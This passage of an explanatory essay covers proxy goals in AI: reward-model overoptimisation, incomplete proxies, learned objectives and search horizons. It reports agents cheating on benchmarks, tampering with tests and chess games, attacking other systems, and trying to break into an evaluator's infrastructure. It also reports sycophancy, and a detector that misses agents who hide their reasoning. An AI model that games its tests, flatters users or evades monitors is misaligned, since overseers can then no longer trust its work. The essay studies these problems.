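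Training also steers the system towards the reward model's errors, because the algorithm favours outputs with high scores, including those the reward model overrates. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in a review of earlier work that optimising a reward model's predictions too hard can lower scores under a stronger reference model. Choosing among finished answers by reward score at runtime carries the same risk.

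The comparisons may also be biased. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to favour agreement. Phan and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by asking nine AI systems for probability estimates with and without a hint of what the user believed or stood to gain. They divided the shift by the largest shift possible in that direction, so a move from 40 to 46 per cent, out of a possible 60 points, would count as 10 per cent. The averages ranged from 9 to 35 per cent. The experiment does not show how much of this came from reward models, since other parts of training can also encourage agreement.

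### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy may omit some of what people value, either because the raters' comparisons don't reveal it or because it takes too long to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm such an omission can do. The state of the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and a person's utility, U, rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and it keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum.

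If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value, because the robot could otherwise lower one further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards. How much harm this does depends on what those lowest values are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when a robot maximises an incomplete proxy, utility falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every utility level, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must have a low enough minimum. If the first condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

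Neth's example, in which value is happiness plus beauty and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, meets the first condition. Beauty cannot fall below zero in the example, so maximising happiness alone still leaves a value of about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −5, the same proxy would leave −0.68, and with a floor of −10 it would leave −5.68. In that last case, the robot would give up 10 units of beauty for about 0.07 extra units of happiness. If the limit applied to x + y instead, the robot could trade beauty for happiness one for one indefinitely without changing the total, and the first condition would fail. The danger therefore arises when each further gain is worth less or requires a larger sacrifice, so that an exchange that is worthwhile at first becomes harmful if it continues for too long.

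Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more work, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and quality are about 7.07 and the other two are zero. The loss stays finite because the limit on the squares also prevents any attribute from falling below −10.

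Letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals doesn't help with every robot. A robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, and against the worst such robot the best policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes nothing, so that it lowers omitted attributes only to raise the others. The person then builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest "sensitivity", roughly the utility gained per unit of resources used. Any small enough step that raises this proxy also raises utility. By updating the proxy often enough, the person can keep raising utility until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

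In the recommender example, revenue and quality are the right choices from the start until all four attributes reach 5. The guarantee ends there, and a person who stops the system at that point gets the full 20. In general, such updates guarantee improvement but not the best result. To prove that the process reaches the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot leave omitted attributes unchanged and that the person always pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one.

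Updating the proxy also takes work, because the person must know how sensitive utility is to all L attributes, including the ones that were too hard to measure. But they only occasionally have to judge small changes from the current state, which is much less work than scoring everything the robot does.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth objected that this model considers only proxies that omit attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that reward every attribute people value but weight them differently than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind reduces human value to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a state that people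 value that little.

In Neth's example, with a floor of zero, the worst states on the frontier have a value of 4.25 and contain either no beauty or no happiness. A proxy that gives beauty one twentieth of the weight of happiness leads to the state without beauty, just as a proxy that ignores beauty does. So including an attribute in the proxy may not protect it at all. But no proxy that rewards both attributes could do worse than 4.25 in this example, so a designer who knows the shape of the frontier can calculate the greatest possible loss.

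Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values in almost every state. In one example, a system controls two railway switches, which together have four settings. People give the best setting a value of 0.9 and a setting that makes two trains crash a value of zero. The proxy matches human values for the other three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so a perfect optimiser chooses the crash. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, one such error is always enough to produce the worst outcome. If people consider some states perfect, the proxy must also be wrong about each of them to produce that outcome. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds, where a proxy can match human values as closely as required on average and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

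Random tests are unlikely to find a single error of this kind, because even thirty switches have more than a billion possible settings, but a powerful optimiser would find it directly.

These theorems show only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural and that estimating the chance of disaster would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. The results also concern optimising power that grows without limit, so a system that searches less may never find the spike.

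### Automatic tests in place of expert review

An expert who reviews a program checks whether it solves the problem, handles unusual inputs, and is clear enough for others to maintain. An automatic test runs the program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the tests are correct and nobody has tampered with them, a pass means only that the program gives the right results on those inputs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the test covers J of the L things that the reviewer values.

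Tests have become common training targets because a computer can run them millions of times. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes the requirements for a test of whether an input triggers a particular known software bug. The developers had tens of thousands of confirmed bugs and needed a test that was "accurate, deterministic, and cheap" to serve as the reward. One existing method accepts an input if it crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. This method wrongly rejects correct answers when the repair is incomplete, and unrelated differences between the two versions can also change the result. The developers rejected a language model as judge because it could give different verdicts on the same input.

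Code can pass a project's tests and still not be ready to merge. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. About 38 per cent of the attempts passed the projects' tests, but reviewers judged none of them fit to merge without further work. The code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. The sample was small and the model dates from early 2025. In March 2026, METR reported on newer agents' solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these solutions.

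In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems and made it easy to tamper with the tests or write code that worked only for the tested cases. A language model judge identified dishonest solutions very well in clear cases, and hidden extra tests improved detection only slightly.

Using a language model as a judge costs more than running a test. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) roughly estimate, without measuring it, that having a leading model read one agent's full record costs about one US cent. Their small detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much. When both were allowed to flag 5 per cent of honest records by mistake, the small detector caught 83 per cent of the dishonest ones and the large model caught 71 per cent. But the detector relied on the agents' written reasoning, and without it caught less than 9 per cent.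 An agent that learned not to mention its shortcuts would therefore escape detection most of the time.

### How often agents cheat

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Many of these systems had exploited a flaw in their training signal. Such accounts cannot show how often systems do this, because nobody records all the runs in which nothing unusual happened. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks to measure the rate.

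CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, protein design and software engineering. Most of its tasks make clear that the agent should work honestly, but contain a clue that leads to something like a reference answer. The agent may explore its surroundings and find the clue, but Phan and colleagues count it as cheating only if the agent then tries to use it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Models' scores, averaged over the ten categories, ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

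The AI security company Gray Swan also measures this behaviour in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
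| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether models cheat when they have to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, in pursuit of a shortcut. Every model attempted it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. AISI used a language model to detect the attempts and treats its figures as lower bounds because that monitor may miss some.

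### Why the rates differ

An agent's cheating rate depends on how often it finds a shortcut and how often it uses the ones it finds. If it finds the planted clue in 80 per cent of runs and uses it in half of those, its cheating rate is 40 per cent. On a benchmark where it found a shortcut in only 20 per cent of runs and still used half of them, the same agent would cheat in 10 per cent of runs. CheatBench plants shortcuts, while AISI's models mostly had to find their own. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discovered fewer clues than current models and used a smaller share of those they discovered. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating in its tests, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

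The choice of tasks also affects the average. CheatBench gives every category equal weight, so a single category can account for more than half of a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 per cent in mathematics and 20 per cent or less in every other category. Without mathematics, its average would fall from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, close to its rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

Small changes in the instructions can have large effects. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that it asked agents to show their ability against other players, instead of to beat the best available chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply. Explicit reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating in other tasks too, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher when told to submit its own work.

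The software that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, can matter even more. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at an average rate of 41.6 per cent in the harness made by its developer, Meta, and 96.6 per cent in a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, but its rate fell from 35 to 5 per cent in creative writing and rose from 25 to 57.5 per cent in board games. A cheating rate therefore depends on the model's instructions, tools and opportunities as well as the model itself, and a low rate may only mean that the benchmark lacked the opportunities that the model would take.

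All these benchmarks measure finished systems, so they do not show which training target produced the behaviour. Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in four games with built-in loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In August 2026, Qi and others at Anthropic published a study of a model they had trained in deliberately flawed environments. Phan and colleagues report that this training produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulated evaluations to obtain higher rewards. Because the flaws were deliberate, the result shows what such training can cause but not how often ordinary training causes it.

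### Cheap tests and careless tests

With enough experts, developers could fix some of these flaws by having someone review every program during training. Code that passes tests but that no maintainer would accept would then no longer receive a full reward. Some fakes also succeed because a proper inspection takes too long. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, describes agents that used an image generator to fake a three-dimensional rendering. Anyone who opened the underlying design file would notice, but someone who only glanced at the picture might not.

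Other flaws would take almost no effort to avoid. A developer saves no computation by leaving the answers where the agent can read them. AISI describes a test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model responded by trying to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. CheatBench imitates careless design by deliberately planting the answers, so its rates measure how agents respond to an available shortcut, not how much value is lost when a cheap but properly protected test replaces an expert. METR's comparisons came closer to measuring that loss.

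The two kinds of flaw can overlap. Checking one environment for leaked answers may take an hour, but checking 10,000 would take one person about five years working full time. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but warns that reducing the problem gets harder as models improve. Removing a leaked answer fixes that flaw, but the tests still won't check whether the code is clear enough for a maintainer to accept.

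## Proxy goals that training builds in to save work at runtime

Designers choose a learning algorithm's loss functions, reward models and tests, but not how the trained network produces its answers. Many networks probably just learn which responses suit which inputs. A network could also learn to plan, by predicting the results of several possible actions and picking the one whose results rank highest by some standard, called its learned objective. This can differ from the training objective, the score the learning algorithm is designed to improve, because the algorithm adjusts the network based on its outputs, not on how it produces them.

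Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward in training. They would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested a similar case in a video game where the agent had to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

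In both cases, nothing in the training data separated the door from its colour or the coin from its place. But a network may learn a proxy even when the data do contain the difference. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. Yet an agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is light, so training does not favour the goal of light, and the button goal takes less computation to pursue.

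### Doing the work once

That saving is the basis of an argument that Hubinger and colleagues call "pre-computation". A planner whose learned objective is the training objective has to predict, before each decision, what every candidate action will do to its surroundings and how those changes will affect the objective. The office-cleaning robot might have to infer that emptying its dustbag now will let it finish the corridor later, which will improve the user's verdict. If an empty bag nearly always helps, training can instead produce a robot whose learned objective rewards an empty bag directly. That robot doesn't have to repeat the inference for every decision, so it can use the time to compare more plans.

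A rough calculation shows how accurate a proxy must be to give better results than the training objective. Suppose a planner can perform a million steps before each decision, and scoring a plan takes 1,000 steps by the objective but only 10 by the proxy. The planner can compare 1,000 plans by the objective or 100,000 by the proxy. Assume that the plans' true values and proxy scores are jointly normal, with correlation r. The best of 1,000 plans by the objective is then on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in true value, while the best of 100,000 by the proxy is on average 4.39r above it. The proxy therefore gives better results when r exceeds 3.24/4.39, or about 0.74.

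With a correlation of 0.9 in training, the proxy yields 3.95, compared with 3.24 for the training objective. If the correlation drops to 0.3 once the system is in use, the proxy yields only 1.32, while the training objective would still yield 3.24. Training does not penalize the proxy for this later drop. More computing power reduces the proxy's advantage. With a hundred times as many steps per decision, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.83 for the proxy to do better, because the extra plans the system can evaluate by using the proxy add less and less.

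The argument holds only if the proxy is related to the training objective in a fairly stable way, since a relation that changed from one training case to the next would not be worth building in. If the argument is right, proxies will probably be more common in complicated environments, where there is more to infer and more proxies to choose from.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that to pursue the training objective through a proxy, a network must model both how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the objective. A robot can't use knowledge of how a clean floor affects the user's verdict until it can predict which actions clean the floor. Since training works through small adjustments that each have to improve performance, it may well produce competent pursuit of proxies first and add the link to the objective later, or never. This part of the argument is informal and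 assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into these two models.

### Penalties on computing time

Developers pay for computation on every request, so they might penalise a network in training for each step it takes. Such a penalty makes planners less likely. Hubinger and colleagues show why with a simple model in which optimisation can happen either during training or at runtime. They measure it in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. The total that benefits each situation is

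(P − f(x))/N + x,

where P is the optimisation that training can supply, N is the number of situations that each need different behaviour, x is the optimisation that the network performs at runtime, and f(x) is the part of P that goes into producing a network capable of it. Training has to spread its effort over all N situations, while a planner can concentrate on the one it is in.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², a formula chosen only for convenience. With 10 situations, the total is highest at x = 5, and planning at runtime contributes less than 1 per cent of it. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, which is 40 per cent of the total. Varied tasks therefore favour planners. Adding a time penalty of 0.8 per unit of x lowers the best x from 50 to 10, and most of the work moves back into training. In this model, producing a planner takes the same effort however varied the situations are.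 This is doubtful, because efficient planners usually exploit the structure of particular problems.

However, the same penalty makes proxy goals more likely among the planners that still arise, because a planner with a proxy goal needs less time. The penalty could therefore either reduce or increase the total number of planners with proxy goals. Suppose that without it, 40 of every 100 trained networks would be planners, and 10 of those would have proxy goals. If the penalty left 10 planners and 9 had proxy goals, the total would fall slightly, but if it left 20 and 18 had proxy goals, the total would nearly double. Nobody has measured these proportions.

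A penalty on the length of the program favours planners, because a general method for solving mazes takes up less space than directions through one long maze. It may also favour the training objective over a large collection of proxies, each of which takes up space, if the training data are varied enough to require them all. A preference for speed favours neither, since the fastest program that fits the data may be a table of stored answers, which can't handle inputs it doesn't contain. Even with a length penalty, Hubinger and colleagues expect several proxy goals to be simpler than the training objective in most cases, because there are so many possible proxies and no training set can rule them all out.

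### Pain, food and reproduction

"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Hubinger and colleagues, uses human evolution as its main example of pre-computation. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain, which usually helped their ancestors reproduce. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain leads the child to avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. These proxies worked well for a long time, but people can now eat enough sugar to harm themselves, and many decide not to have children.

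Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One difficulty is that early humans lacked information as well as computing power. Nothing they could see or touch revealed that DNA existed, so they could not have calculated their genetic fitness however long they thought about it. A language model may have much better information about its training objective, since its training text can include detailed descriptions of how developers train language models. The example shows that selection can produce proxy goals, but not how much of this is due to limited computing power.

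Limited information and limited computation are often hard to separate. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) discusses an explanation by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels for why many people still fear a snake after hearing that it is harmless. In their explanation, people are not very good at telling snakes apart, and someone who tests the advice may not survive to learn from it. A general fear of snakes compensates for both problems, though it is sometimes misplaced.

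In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls such reactions "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects it because of its taste, where natural selection would otherwise act by letting the poison kill the animal. In this account, an organism has many selectors that work on different aspects of a situation and over different periods, and it never adds them up into a single score. If that is right, people are better evidence that selection produces a large collection of local proxies than that it produces a planner with one learned objective.

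Heylighen also argues that language models have no goals of their own. Living things have drives for survival and dominance because they must keep themselves alive and compete for resources. A language model does neither, and its developers select it for usefulness. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that models share those drives, but it is weaker against the pre-computation argument, which requires only a planner and a process that selects it by some score. Heylighen himself expects selection for usefulness to make models sycophantic, and a user's approval is a proxy for having helped the user.

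### Giving a limited agent a different goal

Simulations can test part of the evolutionary explanation, because researchers decide what counts as fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed an agent on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. It learned by trial and error from a reward that the researchers could set separately from fitness.

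Of 3,240 reward functions tested over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, every one that beat the best function rewarding only eating also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but it then ate too rarely. A thirst penalty helps because the agent receives it immediately, while drinking improves fitness only at the next meal.

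Sorg sets out the general task, the optimal reward problem, as

R* = arg max E[U(h)], over all R in a set of candidate rewards,

where h is the history that results when the agent pursues R, and U is the designer's own objective. In words, the designer looks for the reward that makes this particular agent do best by the designer's standards. As long as the designer's objective is among the candidates, the best reward cannot do worse than it. An agent with no limits gains nothing from a different reward, since it would already find the best behaviour with the designer's objective. Any gain must therefore come from making up for a limitation.

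Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird always sees where the worm is, but from some positions it must plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating it. If it plans fewer steps ahead, all its plans from those positions score zero and it moves at random.

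Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same situation. Before weighting, the bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the action in that situation, so it is 0 for an action taken one step ago and 0.9 for one taken ten steps ago. The bonus does not depend on worms, but it makes the bird explore systematically until a worm comes within its planning range. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights for the bonus and the worm reward, then measured the results over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

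The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird does not plan at all, or at depths of 8 and above, where the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour. At depths in between it helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. The bird has five possible actions, so a planner that checked every sequence would need 25 times as many checks to look two steps further. This is good evidence for the central claim of the pre-computation argument, because the researchers changed only the planning depth, and whether a different goal helped depended on it.

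Other experiments in the paper produced larger differences, but they limited something other than planning. When the bird could not see the worm from a distance, it ate about 2 worms in 200,000 steps with the designer's reward, 1,200 when it moved at random, and 14,900 with the best combination of worm reward and bonus. A bird that also kept track of which corridors it had already checked ate about 23,000.

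A different bird could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. With the designer's reward, it kept going in and out of the room and ate 0.0138 worms per step. A penalty for places where the bird's predictions often failed made it walk around the room instead, and it then ate 0.0895 worms per step. The most a bird that avoids the room can eat is 0.0903. The same reward function worked well in a second environment, where a fan blew the bird off course. So a proxy that suits an agent's weakness can be useful beyond the environment the designer chose it for.

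The best reward function also depends on how long the agent has to learn. In an experiment by Sorg, the designer valued a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but to eat a fish, the agent first had to carry a worm to it without eating the worm. The best reward function led the agent to live almost entirely on worms if it had 25,000 steps or fewer, and to fish if it had 26,000 or more. The designer's values were the same in both cases, but an agent with little time did better with a goal it could learn to achieve quickly.

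In all these experiments, researchers found the reward by simulating one candidate after another, then gave it to the agent. That search takes far more computation than any single decision, so it saves computation overall only if the agent uses the result many times. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a method that instead adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. Neither approach shows that ordinary training would build the same goals into a neural network. The bird experiment also leaves untested a case that matters for deployed systems. Because the researchers chose new weights for every planning depth, it does not show what happens when a bird with goals suited to a depth of three suddenly plans eight steps ahead. The bonus might then make it explore when it could have gone straight to the worm.

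### Proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a planner "pseudo-aligned" if it performs well in training even though its learned objective differs from the training objective. They distinguish several ways this can happen.

In proxy alignment, the learned objective is correlated with the training objective. Pursuing the proxy may raise the training score. For example, a robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean them, but if it can scatter the dust again, it will do so to keep sweeping. Alternatively, raising the training score can be a way to achieve the proxy. If a robot's goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, cleaning floors is a good way to do that until it finds a potted plant and can vacuum up the soil instead.

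In approximate alignment, the network learns the training objective with some errors because it cannot represent that objective exactly. For example, it might learn the right scoring rule for cleanliness but give a few kinds of stain slightly wrong weights. A larger network could reduce these errors, but it could also have more room to develop a planner.

In suboptimality alignment, the planner performs well because it is bad at pursuing its learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly predicts that dirt disappears when it cleans. The robot cleans diligently until it acquires a better model of the world. Limited computing time can have the same effect as a false prediction. If a simple plan satisfies both the training objective and the learned one, and a complicated plan satisfies only the learned one, the robot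 will behave well as long as it doesn't have time to find the complicated plan.

*(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, a student's essay, gives the example of a system that controls a city's traffic lights. Its designers want short journeys, but the system learns to minimise the number of cars waiting at red lights. Suppose that at first it can change only the timing of the lights, and that it cuts the average queue from 12 cars to 8 and journeys from 24 minutes to 20. Later it gains control of the electronic road signs and cuts the queue to 3 cars by sending drivers on long detours, which lengthens journeys to 31 minutes.

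If Û is the learned objective and U is minus the journey time, the restricted system had a search shortfall of −31 − (−20) = −11. Every driver's journey was 11 minutes shorter because the system failed to find the best plan by its own objective. A system that had always controlled the signs, but never had time to consider plans involving them, would also change its behaviour in this way if its owner installed a faster computer.

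The essay concedes that a real traffic system would probably receive constant feedback on journey times, which would correct it. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it applies less to a system that its developers no longer train. The categories also overlap, since queue length is an ordinary proxy as well. Suboptimality alignment adds a warning that tests on a slow or restricted version of a system may be a poor guide to how a version with more time to plan will behave, even if its learned objective has not changed.

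### Checking the training objective in use

The learning algorithm must be able to compute the training objective to train with it. Readers of the pre-computation argument have objected that a system in use should therefore be able to compute it too. For example, a self-driving car could keep a running score of its driving and stop safely whenever the score fell below a threshold.

However, a planner needs to predict scores, which is much harder than computing them afterwards. The car can score its last turn at once, but to score a turn it has not yet taken, it has to predict how other drivers will respond, which a proxy avoids. The training score can also be unavailable at runtime, for instance if people labelled the training examples by hand. A running score can still help catch a gradual decline, but it comes too late if a single action causes a disaster.

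The objection is strongest where a system can try something out and undo it. A coding agent can often run its program before submitting it, so it does not need a proxy for whether the program runs. But if its training used hidden tests or a reviewer's opinion, it would still have to predict those.

### Whether trained networks have objectives

All of this assumes that the network plans, but trained networks may not pursue objectives at all. Hubinger and colleagues say it is not trivial to determine whether an AI system optimises for anything. In 2019 they expected learned planners to arise mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also noted that identifying one would be hard, because researchers could tell little from a network's parameters and had no precise general definition of an optimiser.

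In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, without the separate search that normally accompanies it. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. This suggests that training can produce some look-ahead without anyone programming it. It does not show that the network compares plans by an objective of its own, let alone one that differs from the training objective.

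A network could also combine broad abilities with many habits and preferences that do not amount to one objective, much as Heylighen describes for people. Training would still save computation by building in useful regularities, but as rules for what to do rather than goals to plan for. Outside the training conditions, a rule that no longer fits is likely to produce clumsy mistakes, whereas a planner may pursue an unsuitable goal skilfully.

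### Shortcuts in language models

Language models are useful for studying limited computation because they perform a fixed number of successive operations for each word or part of a word they produce. They can do more only by writing out intermediate steps. In 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks that a simple machine solves by reading one symbol at a time. One task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The machine takes one step per symbol, switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1, so 40 symbols take 40 steps.

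A transformer with only a few layers cannot carry out 40 successive steps in one pass, but it can learn a shortcut, such as counting all the 1s at once and then converting the count to "odd" or "even". This works for counts that are common in training. Only about one in 900 random strings of 40 symbols contains 30 or more 1s, so training includes few examples of such high counts. Liu and colleagues found that the learned shortcuts often failed on strings unlike those in training. The network generalised much better when they had it output its intermediate states and also made it favour recent symbols.

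So limited computation per step can lead to shortcuts, and more steps can help remove them. But the shortcut here is in how the network calculates its answer to the same task, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network had acquired a proxy goal.

Longer reasoning does not always help either, because it can introduce a poor proxy that a quicker answer would avoid. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues had language models predict students' grades from habits such as studying and sleeping. With more reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, the most informative feature, and more on plausible but weaker ones. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

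Another experiment from 2025 looks more like suboptimality alignment. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked models to win against a powerful chess program. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game without encouragement, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. More time to think may have helped the reasoning models discover that they could tamper with the game, but their training also differed from that of the older models and could have made them more inclined to do it. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

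No published experiment appears to have isolated limited computation as the cause of a proxy goal in a trained neural network. The bird experiment varied only planning depth, but the researchers had written the planner and rewards themselves. The coin experiment used a trained network, but its training data could not separate the coin from its usual place. A direct test would train identical networks on data that separate the proxy from the training objective, varying only how much computation each network may use per decision. If pre-computation is the cause, the networks with the least computation should follow the proxy most often when the two conflict. Researchers would then have to give those networks more computation without retraining them. If the networks switched to the training objective, the proxy was only a shortcut, but if they pursued the proxy more effectively, it would be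 reasonable to call it a learned objective.

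## Searches that stop before the best answer

To guarantee the right move, a chess program would have to search a large part of the tree of possible continuations. Nau points out in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) that this is physically impossible for large games. Programs therefore search only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they have reached.

### Looking a fixed number of moves ahead

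A program that searches to depth d considers every sequence of d moves and scores each final position with an evaluation function. This function is a quick estimate that may do little more than add up the values of the pieces. The program then works backwards, assuming it will choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs, a procedure called minimax. With 30 possible moves per position, a search to depth 4 ends in 810,000 positions and a search to depth 6 in 729 million.

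The intended objective is to win the game, and the proxy is the estimated score after d moves. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described a weakness of this proxy called the horizon effect, in which the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search interact to cause errors. Course notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* give the example of a program that is about to lose a knight and gives up one pawn after another to postpone the loss.

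Suppose that a pawn is worth 1 point and a knight 3, and that a chess program can't save its knight. It can delay the capture by one round (a move and the opponent's reply) by offering a pawn that the opponent must take first. It has four such pawns, and nothing else affects the score. If it looks only one round ahead, it compares losing a knight with losing a pawn, so it offers the pawn. It faces the same choice in each of the next three rounds and offers another pawn each time. It then has no pawns left to offer and loses the knight too.

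| Rounds searched | Points lost in the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 5, depending on how the program breaks ties |
| 4 | 3 |

Searching two rounds ahead instead of one saves only one point, because losing two pawns still scores better than losing a knight. The program gives up the knight only when it has one pawn left, because its search then covers the loss of both the pawn and the knight. As with the courier, searching slightly further ahead may barely improve the result.

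Searching further only where it matters can work better. A program that kept searching while its knight was under attack would calculate that each pawn it gives up adds to the loss. The Chessprogramming wiki lists two common methods of this kind: quiescence search, which examines captures beyond the depth limit until the position settles down, and extensions that search further after a check. These methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, and the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called it an unresolved defect in 1992.

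### Discounting the future

A planner can also shorten its horizon gradually, by giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the reward one step later. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The limit is soft. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 10 steps still carry 35 per cent of the total weight.

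Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points in ten steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.81, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.70, so the agent takes the single point. This is the right choice if the designer prefers early rewards that strongly. But designers often lower γ only because planning over a long horizon takes more computation, and in that case the discounted sum is a proxy for what they want.

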